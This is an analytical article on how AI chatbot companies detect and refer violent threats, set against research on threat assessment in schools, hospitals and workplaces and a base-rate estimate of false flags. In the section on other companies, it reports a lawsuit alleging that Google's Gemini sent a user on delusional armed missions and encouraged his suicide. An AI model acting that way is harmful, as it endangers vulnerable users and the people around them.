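An alert about violence could be very useful, because a parent can do things that no chatbot company can. In the last version of Owen's case, his father knew that the pistol was missing. But the parent must already have linked the accounts, and the alert may arrive late if OpenAI sends it only after closing an account.

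The alerts also have to work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that some promised protections were not working. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered findings that the safeguards had failed to tell parents about suicide risk. A parent who has turned the alerts on may assume that no alert means no danger, so a missed alert could be worse than having no alerts at all.

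In August 2025, OpenAI proposed letting adult users choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, promised the feature "soon", and the company said "soon" again in April.

A trusted contact suits a user who is afraid of what he might do to himself. It is less suitable for threats against others, because someone planning an attack has little reason to name a person who would stop it. The contact could even be the target, since an abusive husband might have named his wife.

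### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users.

The figure is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a close reading of the announcement, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new rule led to more referrals. OpenAI also did not publish how many accounts it banned or chats it ended. To judge the accuracy of the referrals, a researcher would at least need to know what the police found. Judging what the system misses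 would require following up some cases that reviewers dismissed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation in the first half of 2026, which go to a national clearinghouse in the United States. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments, but it gives no count of the company's own referrals over violence. One reason for the difference may be that federal law requires companies to report child exploitation material. Marple recalled that such material made up most of what his team reported to law enforcement when he worked at OpenAI.

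OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report is to cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymized examples, and updates are planned every six months. If the report gives only totals, readers will learn how many cases the company handles but little about whether it makes good decisions.

The people who make those decisions may have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

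Delay is a serious problem. Owen wrote on a Wednesday about that Friday, and OpenAI's April post sets no deadline for reviewing a flag. If flags wait more than two days, a reviewer might understand a message like Owen's and still be too late. Lowering the threshold for flags would in principle catch more dangerous users, but it would also lengthen the queue unless the company hired more reviewers.

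### Beyond OpenAI

Threat assessment professionals told Mother Jones that they had seen urgent cases involving other companies' chatbots, which they declined to name. In the clearest public example, a father sued Google in March 2026 after the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, in Florida. The suit alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent Gavalas on delusional missions, and that on one of them he went armed to the area around Miami's airport and came close to carrying out a mass attack. It also alleges that Gemini later encouraged his suicide.

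The suit also claims that Google had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. Google replied that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect. If the number is right, Google's software repeatedly detected sensitive content, and the weak point was the response to those flags. It is unclear from the number alone whether a person ever read the flagged chats.

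Internet companies have dealt with threats for much longer than AI companies have. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that his team researches the user before deciding whether a threat is urgent enough to report. They look into where the person lives, what they have posted before, including on other platforms, and whether they seem able to carry out the threat. Zadig and several colleagues have worked in law enforcement.

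This is closer to threat assessment than reading one account is, because the team checks the words against other information. It also means that a company looks into the life of a customer who may have done nothing wrong. Even then, Zadig doesn't think his team can be sure what a user intends. Marple goes further and would have the police, not company employees, decide which threats are credible. That would relieve companies of a judgment they are badly placed to make, but they would also report many more harmless people to the police.

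All these procedures work only if the company can look at the chats. Under most corporate plans, chats are largely closed to the AI company because businesses want to keep control of their data. Mother Jones counted more than nine million ChatGPT users on such plans. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but an industry source called them "a total blind spot" and doubted that anyone would notice an employee who began to write about violence.

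One threat assessment leader told the magazine of about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces. So few cases from one person's practice can't show how common the problem is. An employer has some of the advantages that a school has. It can talk to the employee and to colleagues, and it may be able to read chats on the company's account. If someone there is looking, the employer may be better placed than the AI company to notice a threat from one of these users.

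## Does threat assessment make schools safer?

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check whether its referrals prevent violence, but researchers have studied threat assessment in schools since the early 2000s. They have fairly good evidence that it changes how schools treat students who make threats, and much weaker evidence that it prevents violence. No study shows that it has reduced school shootings.

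### The randomized trial

The strongest study is a randomized trial that Cornell, Allen and Fan published in 2012. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes its design. A school district with 40 schools and about 32,000 students randomly chose 20 schools to get threat assessment training first. The other 20 waited a year and served as the control group. The trained schools used an early, seven-step version of CSTAG, while the control schools relied on zero tolerance.

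Over one school year, staff identified 201 students who had threatened violence, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the control schools. The researchers compared how the schools responded.

| Response to the student | Trained schools | Control schools | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
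| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 3.98 means that the odds of counseling were about four times as high in the trained schools, after adjusting for the student's sex and race, the school level and the severity of the threat. Going by the percentages, students in those schools were a little more than twice as likely to get counseling. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* incorrectly says they were four times as likely. Students in the trained schools were also about half as likely to get a long-term suspension (more than ten days out of school). These effects are still large, and because chance decided which schools trained first, the training probably caused them.

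But the trial measured whether staff did what the training had told them to do. The researchers had also considered comparing how many students carried out their threats, but they didn't because only seven did in the two groups together. Even if five of the seven had been in control schools, it would have meant little, since seven coin tosses come out at least that uneven almost half the time. The trial therefore can't show that threat assessment prevented violence or that it was safe to keep more of these students in school.

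Fewer suspensions may be worth having anyway. Cornell and Lovegrove cite research that suspended students tend to misbehave more afterward and are more likely to drop out. This is probably partly because schools suspend students who are already in trouble. But a long suspension also makes it harder for a team to monitor a student it is worried about.

If threat assessment does prevent violence, it may be because more students get counseling, not because teams are good at judging which threats are serious. An AI company that only flags and reports users would not get that benefit.

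### Schools that chose it and schools that did not

Other studies compare schools that adopted the model on their own with schools that did not. *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, by Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, covered 280 high schools in Virginia. Of these, 95 used the University of Virginia's model, 131 used a local procedure and 54 used no threat assessment. Ninth graders in schools using the university's model reported less bullying and were more willing to seek help about threats. Those schools also averaged 10 long-term suspensions, compared with 15 in the other two groups. The researchers adjusted for school size, poverty, neighborhood crime and several other differences, but they could not adjust for the principal's attitude. Principals who volunteer for a new approach to discipline may already have been slower to suspend students.

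A later study reduced this problem by following schools over time. Cornell and Lovegrove report that long-term suspensions fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 students in 23 high schools that adopted the model, while the rate in 26 other schools stayed at 10.9. Recorded bullying fell from 5.3 to 1.1 per 1,000 students in the first group and rose from 1.2 to 2.0 in the second. The fall in suspensions is more convincing than the fall in bullying, because the adopting schools began with a lower suspension rate than the other schools but more than four times as much recorded bullying. A school may well adopt a new program after an unusually bad year, and the next year is then likely to be better even without the program.

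The same caution applies to a study in Memphis, where a central team assessed 209 students whose principals thought they deserved a long suspension. At least 110 of them had threatened to shoot, stab or kill someone. The University of Virginia reports that the researchers found no sign that any of the 209 carried out a threat, and that the students' disciplinary referrals fell by about 55 percent over the rest of the year. But the team probably met these students at one of their worst moments, and the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have calmed down anyway.

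The comparison that comes closest to measuring safety covers Virginia's middle schools. Students in 166 schools that used the model reported less aggression than students in 119 schools without threat assessment and 47 schools with another version of it, and their teachers felt safer. But these schools, too, had chosen the model themselves, so the difference may be because calmer schools were more likely to choose it.

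The kind of threat assessment a school uses may also matter. Maeng, Cornell and Huang compared 657 students in schools that used CSTAG with 661 in schools that used a more general approach. The odds of suspension were 41 percent lower in the CSTAG schools. This is some evidence that having a threat assessment team is not enough by itself to change how a school disciplines students.

### What happened after thousands of threats

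Two states have published results for very large numbers of cases. Virginia required every public school to have a threat assessment team by July 2014. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) reports that schools documented more than 12,000 cases in the 2017–18 school year. In about 97 percent of these, the student never tried to carry out the threat. Fewer than 1 percent ended in a fight or assault, and apparently none ended in a serious injury.

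Schools reported these figures themselves in a state safety survey, which stopped collecting details of individual cases in 2016. Most of the cases in 2017–18 involved students who had threatened to harm only themselves, so the total is weaker evidence about violence against others than it seems.

The Florida study is larger and more detailed. Maeng collected 23,135 assessments for the 2021–22 school year from districts that enroll about 90 percent of the state's public school students. Teams classified about 82 percent of the cases as transient threats or no threat. The table shows what happened in the 14,345 cases for which districts reported both the classification and the outcome.

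| Team's classification | Cases | Student tried, but someone stopped it | Student carried out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a threat | 2,957 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Transient | 8,667 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 21.4% | 12.5% |

Overall, students carried out 5.9 percent of the threats, which here means they assaulted someone. Most of these assaults were probably fights, since the largest group followed threats to hit or fight somebody.

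The report lists 33 cases that led to a serious injury, such as a broken bone. That is 0.23 percent of the 14,345 cases in the table, or 0.14 percent of all 23,135 assessments. The 0.23 percent figure is probably too low, because schools supplied injury data for only 507 of the 839 assaults in the table's cases. If the other 332 assaults led to serious injuries at the same rate, the total would be about 55 cases, or 0.38 percent, which is still low.

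Students tried to carry out about 34 percent of the threats that teams classified as substantive and 7 percent of the rest, including attempts that someone stopped. A substantive threat was therefore about five times as likely to lead to an attempt. That difference is useful, but it is far smaller than the 36-fold difference in the earlier sample of 844 Virginia cases. And 376 of the 839 assaults, or 45 percent, followed a threat that the team had classified as transient or as no threat at all. Maeng calls the teams' judgments "highly accurate, but not perfect", which seems to overstate their accuracy.

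These numbers may understate how well the teams did. Some schools may have recorded a threat as carried out because of a fight that happened before the assessment, then classified the threat as transient because the quarrel was over. One district supplied 138 of the 312 transient threats that students carried out, so its record-keeping may explain many of them. Protective action after substantive threats may also have narrowed the gap, as in the Virginia sample.

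Record-keeping probably also explains much of the difference between the states. Florida schools recorded attempts to carry out about 12 percent of threats, four times the share in Virginia, but Florida students are unlikely to have been that much more determined to act on their threats. Of the 52 Florida districts that reported outcomes, 21 recorded no assaults after a threat, while the other 31 recorded 843 in total.

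Neither state's results include a comparison with schools that had no threat assessment. Florida's law required it everywhere, so there were no such schools to study. Most student threats would presumably come to nothing anyway, so a state that did little about them could also report that students carried out only a few. Maeng acknowledges that the results do not prove that the assessments prevented violence. The results also apply only to CSTAG, which Florida has since replaced with its own model.

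The Florida data show that teams often did more than classify threats. *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?* (Maeng, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) found that about three-quarters of the students received some kind of service, and a third received mental health services. Schools still gave 26 percent of the students out-of-school suspensions, so threat assessment had not replaced ordinary discipline.

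Some people fear that an assessment will derail a student's education. Maeng, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?*, followed 2,287 assessed students from 202 Florida high schools. These students dropped out about as often as other students and failed state tests less often, although those who had made substantive threats did worse than the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but a better test would compare them with similar students who had made threats but never been assessed.

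### Why no study shows fewer shootings

Cornell told the National Academies workshop that research cannot prove CSTAG prevents school shootings, because shootings are so rare that a study would have to be very large. Suppose one school in 10,000 has a planned shooting each year, and threat assessment would prevent half of them. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 500,000 years of school operation in each group, with and without threat assessment, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. If Virginia divided its roughly 2,000 public schools equally between the two groups, the trial would take about 500 years.

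A national study would be faster, but researchers would struggle to find control schools because most states now require or strongly encourage threat assessment. They also can't count the shootings that teams prevented, because case records don't show which students would have attacked.

Cornell also said that schools using the model had resolved thousands of threats without a shooting or a death. This is true of the schools in the studies, but a few years without a shooting is weak evidence that the model prevents them. At the rate in the example, 2,000 schools without any threat assessment would go about five years, on average, between shootings.

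A trial could still show whether threat assessment prevents ordinary violence. If assaults followed 6 percent of threats in one group of schools and 3 percent in the other, researchers would have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with about 750 threats in each group. They would need somewhat more because cases from the same school tend to be alike. The 2012 trial had only about 100 in each group, but Florida's schools assess more than enough threats in a single year. Where the law requires every school to have a team, researchers could randomly give some teams better training or more counselors. Such a trial would at least measure safety rather than discipline, although fewer assaults would not prove that there would be fewer shootings.

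### Who did the research

RTI International, a research institute, has conducted the most systematic review of the whole field. It examined 118 articles on threat assessment in all settings, then looked more closely at 32 studies of schools published by April 2024. Joshua Hendrix of RTI told the National Academies workshop that half of the 32 collected data at a single point in time and had no comparison group. Four others also collected data at a single point but had a comparison group, and two had key features of a randomized trial, such as random assignment of schools. More than half of the studies evaluated CSTAG or its predecessor, and more than half took place in Virginia. Surveys were the most common source of data.

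So the evidence on discipline comes from a few good studies and a larger number of weak ones that mostly agree with them, while the evidence on safety comes almost entirely from weak studies. Hendrix also noted that most of the quantitative studies of discipline or safety did not account for how well each school carried out the process, and that the evidence on the psychological effects of assessment on students is mixed.

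The Learning Policy Institute found that researchers at the University of Virginia conducted the large majority of studies. Cornell led much of this research, including the randomized trial and the Virginia project. He has a financial interest in CSTAG, including its training, and a state that adopts the model after reading the results may pay for that training.

The Florida project had several safeguards. Jennifer Maeng led it, and neither she nor three of the other investigators had a financial interest in the training. The US Department of Justice, which funded the study, approved a plan to protect its independence, and an outside advisory board reviewed the work at several stages. The final report discloses Cornell's interest and includes results unfavorable to the model, such as the 376 assaults after threats that teams had not taken seriously. These are good reasons to trust the numbers,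 but Cornell and his colleagues helped choose the questions, and the safeguards do not replace a trial by people with no connection to the model. Cornell told the workshop that his group was already studying about 500 more schools in six states.

### Teams that exist on paper

All public schools in Virginia said they had a threat assessment team, but Cornell and Maeng report that 24 percent of schools conducted no formal assessment in 2017–18, and 13 percent of teams never met. Only 53 percent of high school staff knew that their school had a formal process, and a teacher who doesn't know about the team is unlikely to bring it a worrying essay.

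Researchers have had trouble measuring how much it matters whether schools carry out threat assessment well. Cornell and Maeng scored each Virginia school on seven indicators, such as training, meetings and record-keeping. The scores had almost no correlation with suspension rates. Students felt slightly safer in middle schools with higher scores, but not in high schools with higher scores. The indicators were crude. One was the team's rating of its own work, and half the teams gave themselves ten out of ten.

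Cornell, Konold and colleagues (2026), in *School team fidelity in behavioral threat assessment*, developed a better measure of fidelity with 584 team members from 314 schools. Teams that followed CSTAG more closely worked in schools that removed fewer students, and were more likely to believe they had prevented violence. The second finding is weak evidence because the same people reported how well they followed the model and how well it worked.

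Investigations of two shootings show in more detail what can go wrong. At Arapahoe High School in Colorado, staff did assess the student. According to CBS News, a staff member overheard him in a parking lot on September 3, 2013, threatening to kill another employee, who was so frightened he considered resigning. The student was back in class within a week. On December 13, he shot and killed a fellow student, Claire Davis, and then himself.

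Goodrum and Woodward (2016), in *Report on the Arapahoe High School Shooting*, reconstructed the case from sworn testimony and the sheriff's records. An assistant principal who had never taken the district's training conducted the assessment with one colleague and without the school's police officer. The two ticked 5 of the form's 24 risk factors, and Goodrum and Woodward judged that they could have ticked at least seven more. They rated the student a low concern. The district reviewed only medium and high ratings, so nobody there checked this one. Similarly, once OpenAI decided in June 2025 that a case fell below its threshold, nobody outside the company could correct the mistake.

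The school held one follow-up meeting, on September 26. Over the following months, some staff learned that the student had a gun and had lost his temper in class, but they did not reopen the case. At least ten students were worried about his anger or his gun. One told a counselor, and none used the state's anonymous tip line.

Goodrum and Woodward list more than twenty decisions that they consider mistakes. They made the list knowing about the shooting, and a similar search through the files of harmless students might turn up equally careless assessments. So the list doesn't show that any one of these mistakes led to the shooting. But a gun and a new outburst should have made any team reassess a student who had already threatened to kill someone. Arapahoe's process was also more formal and structured than those at most schools the reviewers had worked with, according to a review quoted in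 training slides from Virginia DCJS (2023), the state's criminal justice agency.

Oxford High School in Michigan did not conduct a threat assessment of the sophomore who killed four students and injured seven other people at the school on November 30, 2021. According to a report published by Oxford Community Schools (2023), several employees had noticed disturbing behavior, statements or drawings that day and the day before. The district had a written threat assessment policy and an accompanying form. Campus Safety's *Final Oxford High School Shooting Report Released* quotes the investigators' finding that the high school's staff knew of neither.

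That morning, the student had drawn a gun and a bleeding body during math class. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organization, a counselor and the dean of students then met with him and his parents. Nobody from the school asked whether he could get a weapon, and the parents didn't mention that his father had bought him a gun four days earlier. Staff returned his backpack without looking inside and wrote him a pass to class. He began shooting less than two hours after the meeting.

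Guidepost Solutions, the consulting firm that investigated for the district, concluded that proper threat assessment and suicide intervention could have prevented the shooting. Its evidence had gaps, since 70 of the 161 people it asked to interview refused or did not reply, including both employees who had met with the student that morning. Claims that a better process would have stopped an attack are usually hard to check, but this one is more plausible than most because a search of the student's backpack would have found the gun, ammunition and a journal about shooting up the school.

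## Does it work in workplaces, universities and hospitals?

Outside schools, there is even less evidence that threat assessment prevents violence. Hospitals are the best-measured setting, because patients attack staff often enough for researchers to count the attacks. The hospital trial with the best results tested prevention plans for whole units, not the assessment of individual patients. A trial of a team that worked with individual patients found no change in the patients' recorded behavior.

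### How a workplace team differs

A school team deals mostly with the school's own students. A workplace team may have to assess an employee, someone who was fired last year, an angry customer, or an employee's violent partner. The employer may have no records on the partner and no way to make him come to an interview.

The team's members are different too. At NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, the violence risk group includes clinicians and staff from security, human resources, legal and investigations, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). Human resources staff know the employee's record and can arrange leave or a transfer. Lawyers advise on what the employer may ask and whom it may tell, and security staff control who enters the building. Some teams also have a mental health professional, who may use a guide such as the WAVR-21.

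At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest American hospital system, staff take concerns about patients to a Disruptive Behavior Committee and concerns about co-workers to an Employee Threat Assessment Team, according to Relias Media's *VHA tackles risks of HC violence*. The employee teams have been harder to establish. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Management of Disruptive and Violent Behavior in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2018) reports that 34 percent of the 29 facilities inspectors visited had neither an employee team nor an acceptable substitute. Some directors were confused about an earlier ban on the teams, which had followed union opposition. Unions have reason to be wary, since a team's findings could lead to a member being fired.

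No published study appears to have tested whether these teams prevent violence at ordinary companies. Few companies would have enough serious cases to study, and a company that published its mistakes might be sued over them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) describes a study with the University of Nebraska that identified 15 practices for running a team in any sector. The university's *Operational Components Related to the Development Implementation* (2025) warns that a team may not last if experienced members leave or leaders stop supporting it. This research is useful to an employer that has already decided to have a team, but it is not evidence that the team will make anyone safer.

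### Universities after Virginia Tech

In April 2007, a student at Virginia Tech killed 32 people. A state review panel found that professors, campus police, counselors and disciplinary staff had each known something worrying about him, but nobody had combined the information. Some of them wrongly believed that privacy law barred them from sharing it. Virginia then required its public colleges to set up threat assessment teams, and many colleges in other states created them too.

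The case strongly supports giving someone the job of combining such reports, but it can't show how often a team that did so would stop an attack. Surveys of college teams mostly describe their members and the cases they handle. They don't compare violence at similar colleges with and without teams. Campus shootings are also as hard to study as school shootings.

A university team also has less control than a school team. Its students are adults, so it may not be able to involve their parents, and a suspended student may still live across the street from campus.

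### The 92 percent figure

Violence injures private hospital workers about four times as often as private-sector workers overall. The best-known attempt to reduce it was at the VA hospital in Portland, Oregon, which used flags, or notes on patients' records that warn staff about past violence. David Drummond and two colleagues there published a study of the flags in 1989.

Relias Media's *‘Flagging’ disruptive patients reduces violence* describes how the program worked in 2002. Staff reported any dangerous behavior, including verbal threats, to a committee. The committee interviewed the staff involved and decided what to do, which might mean only giving those staff extra training. If a patient had assaulted someone or made repeated threats, the committee could flag the patient's record. When the patient next registered, a warning appeared on the computer screen with a soft tone. Staff might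 then treat the patient ahead of others, ask police to stand outside the room or check for weapons. The committee reviewed each flag every two years.

The 1989 study found that violent incidents fell by 91.5 percent after the program began, but the paper's title refers to violence "among high-risk patients", not all patients. When the program began, 23 percent of the patients involved in dangerous incidents were responsible for 38 percent of the incidents. Even if the hospital had stopped every incident involving that group, 62 percent would have remained, and flagging a patient can't prevent the incident that led to the flag.

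The study compared patients before and after they were flagged, without a control group. Like the students in the Memphis study, many of these patients would probably have behaved better the next year anyway. The hospital also sent violent patients certified letters warning that they could lose their right to care there. Some may have stopped coming, which would have reduced violence at the hospital. The flags may still have helped, but the true effect was probably well below 92 percent.

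Drummond said in 2002 that the hospital was "virtually eliminating violence" among flagged patients. In one quarter of that year, these patients made 76 visits to the emergency department, and staff reported two disruptive incidents. That is a low number, but nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the flags.

Researchers still cite the Portland result. *Use of Flags in the Electronic Medical Record*, by Yass, Walker and colleagues, mentions a 91 percent reduction without describing the study's design. *Flagged and at risk*, by Schill, Luginbuhl and Leiberg (2026), attributes a 92 percent decline to a 2022 paper, though this is probably the Portland figure.

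Newer studies are less encouraging. Ferguson, Trombley and Berry, in *Effectiveness and RN Perceptions of Behavioral Flags in the ED*, found that 47 percent of 65 flagged patients were violent again, compared with 29 percent of patients whom staff had not flagged after an incident. *Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy* examined 502 reports of violence against paramedics and found that the odds of violence on later calls were about six times as high with a flag. Staff presumably flagged the patients who worried them most, so these results don't mean that flags cause violence. They suggest that staff are fairly good at identifying people who will be violent again, but not that flags prevent the violence.

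Even so, 96 percent of the 25 emergency nurses in the first of these studies agreed that flags helped keep them and their co-workers safe. Many nurses interviewed for *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* used a flag as a reminder to be careful, which may explain this view. The researchers thought it unlikely that flags could prevent violence altogether, but a nurse who stands nearer the door may avoid an injury even if the patient is just as angry.

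### The VA's committees

The VA extended the Portland approach to all its hospitals. In fiscal year 2009, those hospitals referred 6,472 cases to Disruptive Behavior Committees, and a quarter of them led to a national flag for violent or disruptive behavior.

*Managing disruptive patients in health care* (Hodgson, Mohr and colleagues, 2012), which Drummond also worked on, is the most favorable evaluation. The researchers surveyed the chiefs of staff at 140 VA hospitals about their committees and compared the answers with assault reports and injury claims for 2009 and 2010. Hospitals where the chief of staff thought the committee worked well tended to have larger reductions in assaults. But a chief of staff whose hospital has become calmer will naturally think well of its committee, even if the committee didn't cause the improvement.

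Inspectors who read the patients' records found a much less orderly system. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Management of Disruptive Patient Behavior at VA Medical Facilities* (2013) covers all 889 patients whom 30 facilities referred to their committees in a year. About 57 percent had been verbally aggressive and 17 percent physically violent. Others had slammed doors or threatened to sue.

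Fewer than 2 percent of the patients' health records contained a formal risk assessment, though the share of patients assessed was probably higher because committees kept many of their documents elsewhere. But officials at 12 of the 30 facilities said they used no formal assessment tool, and the other 18 used one only in selected cases. Many of these committees were therefore not doing structured threat assessment, so we can learn little from their results about how well it works.

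National flags were also slow to be assigned. They are supposed to warn staff of an immediate threat, but the median time to assign one was 30 days, and about 15 percent took more than 100. Staff would often have had no warning if a violent patient came back the following week.

In 2018, the inspectors found that most facilities listed the right people as committee members, but those people often missed meetings. VA police missed more than half the meetings at 18 percent of facilities, and patient advocates did so at 39 percent. When they are absent, the committee may not learn about earlier incidents from the police or hear the patient's side from the advocate.

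### What the trials found

Arnetz, Hamblin and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial in seven hospitals in the American Midwest, reported in *Preventing Patient-to-Worker Violence in Hospitals*. They chose units with high rates of violence and randomly assigned 21 to a violence prevention program and 20 to a control group. In each program unit, a small group met once with the supervisor for up to 45 minutes, presented three years of data comparing violence in the unit with the whole hospital system, and asked for an action plan. Units then chose their own measures, such as panic alarms, more security rounds or training in how to calm patients. The program did not include assessments of individual patients.

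The table shows violent events and resulting injuries per 100 full-time staff.

| Period | Events, program units | Events, control units | Injuries, program units | Injuries, control units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 8.1 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| First six months after | 6.7 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 7–12 months | 9.8 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 13–18 months | 11.6 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 19–24 months | 13.8 | 15.4 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

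In the first six months, the rate of violent events relative to each group's starting rate was 52 percent lower in the program units than in the control units. This was mostly because violence rose sharply in the control units, and the small fall in the program units could easily have been chance. The difference in violent events then disappeared. In the last six months, injuries were 63 percent lower by the same measure, but that result is based on 10 injuries in one group and 21 in the other.

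Only these two of the eight comparisons showed statistically significant differences. The difference is smaller when the four periods are pooled. Compared with the three years before, violent events rose by roughly 29 percent in the program units and 47 percent in the control units. Staff also failed to report about 88 percent of violent events, so a small change in reporting habits could have changed the results a lot. The program may have helped for a while, and a 45-minute meeting is short enough to be worth repeating. *A participatory and comprehensive intervention to improve violence prevention* (Andersen, Jaspers and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extensive program in Danish prisons, probation services and psychiatric wards, with mixed results.

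*Promoting patient and nurse safety* (Hasselblad, Morrison and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial closest to individual threat assessment. A psychiatric nurse and a social worker, who could consult a psychiatrist, helped staff manage disruptive patients. The team switched between two hospital units every month, so each unit served as a control for the other. Among 3,800 patients, the researchers found no difference in violence risk or injurious behavior between those in the unit with the team and those in the unit without it. Nurses still rated the team the most helpful support they had.

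This is disappointing, but it doesn't prove such teams are useless. Staff had recorded behavioral problems in only 203 hospital stays, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Nurses may also have kept using what they learned after the team moved on, which would make the two groups more alike.

A larger study found that a warning alone might work about as well as a warning plus a team. Kim, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *A workplace violence prevention program targeting high-risk patients in emergency departments*, followed 77,424 patients in Michigan. Nurses completed a seven-item checklist for each patient on arrival. For the first two months, they did nothing more with it. For the next four, staff put a warning sign by the bed or outside the room of patients with high scores. In the last four, a nurse, a doctor or other clinician, a social worker and a security officer also met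 to plan those patients' care.

The share of patients who were violent fell from 0.93 percent to 0.68 percent with the signs, a drop of 2.5 patients per 1,000. With the meetings it was 0.62 percent, but that further drop was small enough to be due to chance. The study was not randomized, so the first drop could have other causes, such as the season or nurses recording fewer incidents over time. The signs are still promising because they cost almost nothing, while each meeting takes four people away from other work.

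### What happens when the person is sent away

An employer can permanently remove a dangerous person, which a public school usually can't do. Dismissal takes away the employee's badge and daily contact with possible targets. But it may also give the person a new grievance, and it ends most of the employer's chances to notice that things are getting worse. CFMA's *Threat Assessment*, from an association of construction finance managers, describes a suspended worker who said that two of his bosses should watch out if he lost his job. Firing him would have met the condition he had set, but keeping him on could have left the two bosses working beside him.

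Security professionals worry that a badly handled dismissal can turn a struggling employee into an immediate threat, as Alan Saquella argued in Security Magazine in 2025. This is plausible, and some people have attacked workplaces that fired them. But nobody seems to have compared threatening employees who were dismissed with similar ones who kept their jobs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Such a comparison would be difficult because employers are more likely to fire the people who frighten them most.

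VA hospitals could once ban violent patients from everything except emergency care, and 32 of 140 facilities reported banning or barring patients in 2009. Federal rules later prohibited the hospitals from cutting off care. Researchers could have compared assaults before and after the change, but in 2013 the VA still had no national database of violent incidents by patients.

VA hospitals now limit when, where and how a violent patient gets care. They can require the patient to check in with the police, see a particular doctor or come at certain hours. In the 2013 review, the measures included a police check-in for 25 percent of the patients whose records showed a response. Only 1 percent were banned from a main facility, and they were offered care elsewhere. The hospital reduces the danger to staff but still sees the patient regularly and can notice changes.

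A safety flag can keep patients from getting care even when they aren't formally banned. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Emergency Room Workplace Violence Electronic Behavioral Alerts May Be Prone to Bias* reports that flagged patients left before completing their care in 7.8 percent of later visits, compared with 1.5 percent for patients without flags. Flagged patients may have been more impatient to begin with, so the flags probably don't explain the whole difference. Schill and colleagues report that other hospitals have refused to accept flagged patients and that home care was hard to arrange.

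Schill's team checked 100 of those flags at a Wisconsin hospital and found only 11 that needed no change. It recommended removing 15 and moving 5 to a lower risk level, and most of the rest lacked basic details such as the date of the incident. Patients aged 71 to 90 had 37 percent of the flags, and more than half of these patients had dementia or a similar condition. A patient who becomes aggressive while confused needs a different response from someone who makes a deliberate threat.

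Hospitals can easily leave old flags in place. The VA requires a review of each flag at least every two years, but *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) reports that the VA has no central data on how often staff remove them. The VA had about 20,000 active flags in November 2025, including flags for suicide risk and for patients who might wander off.

An AI company that closes an account faces the same tradeoff as an employer that fires someone. It stops providing help through that account, but it can no longer monitor the user unless it detects their return, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case. It could instead restrict the account and keep reviewing it, much as a VA hospital keeps treating a violent patient under conditions. That would preserve a source of warning, but the company would have to keep serving someone it considers dangerous and have somebody read what that person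 wrote.

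## How often would a chat system flag the wrong person?

Almost nobody who uses a chatbot will attack anyone, so even a very accurate filter that scanned every chat would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. A second check could remove most of these false flags, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

### 900 attackers among 900 million users

OpenAI says 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Nobody knows what share of them will attack someone in the coming year, but if it were one in a million, there would be 900 attackers.

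Suppose a filter checks every user once, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It catches 810 of the 900 attackers. It also flags one in every thousand harmless users, or about 900,000 people. The positive predictive value is 810 ÷ 900,810, or 0.09 percent, so about one flagged person in 1,100 is an attacker.

The company can't send the police 900,000 names, so somebody has to review the flags first. Suppose this review is exactly as accurate as the filter and its errors are independent of the filter's. The reviewer is then no more likely to flag a harmless person whom the filter flagged than any other harmless person.

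| | Future attackers | Harmless users | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | about 900 million | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 810 | about 900,000 | 0.09% |
| Also flagged by the reviewer | 729 | about 900 | 45% |

Nearly half of the 1,629 people who remain are dangerous, which is a large improvement, and police could reasonably look into all of them. That is about twice as many people as OpenAI would refer in a year at its recent rate. However, the reviewer also clears 81 attackers whom the filter had flagged. The two stages together miss 171 of the 900 attackers, including 90 whom the reviewer never sees because the filter didn't flag them.

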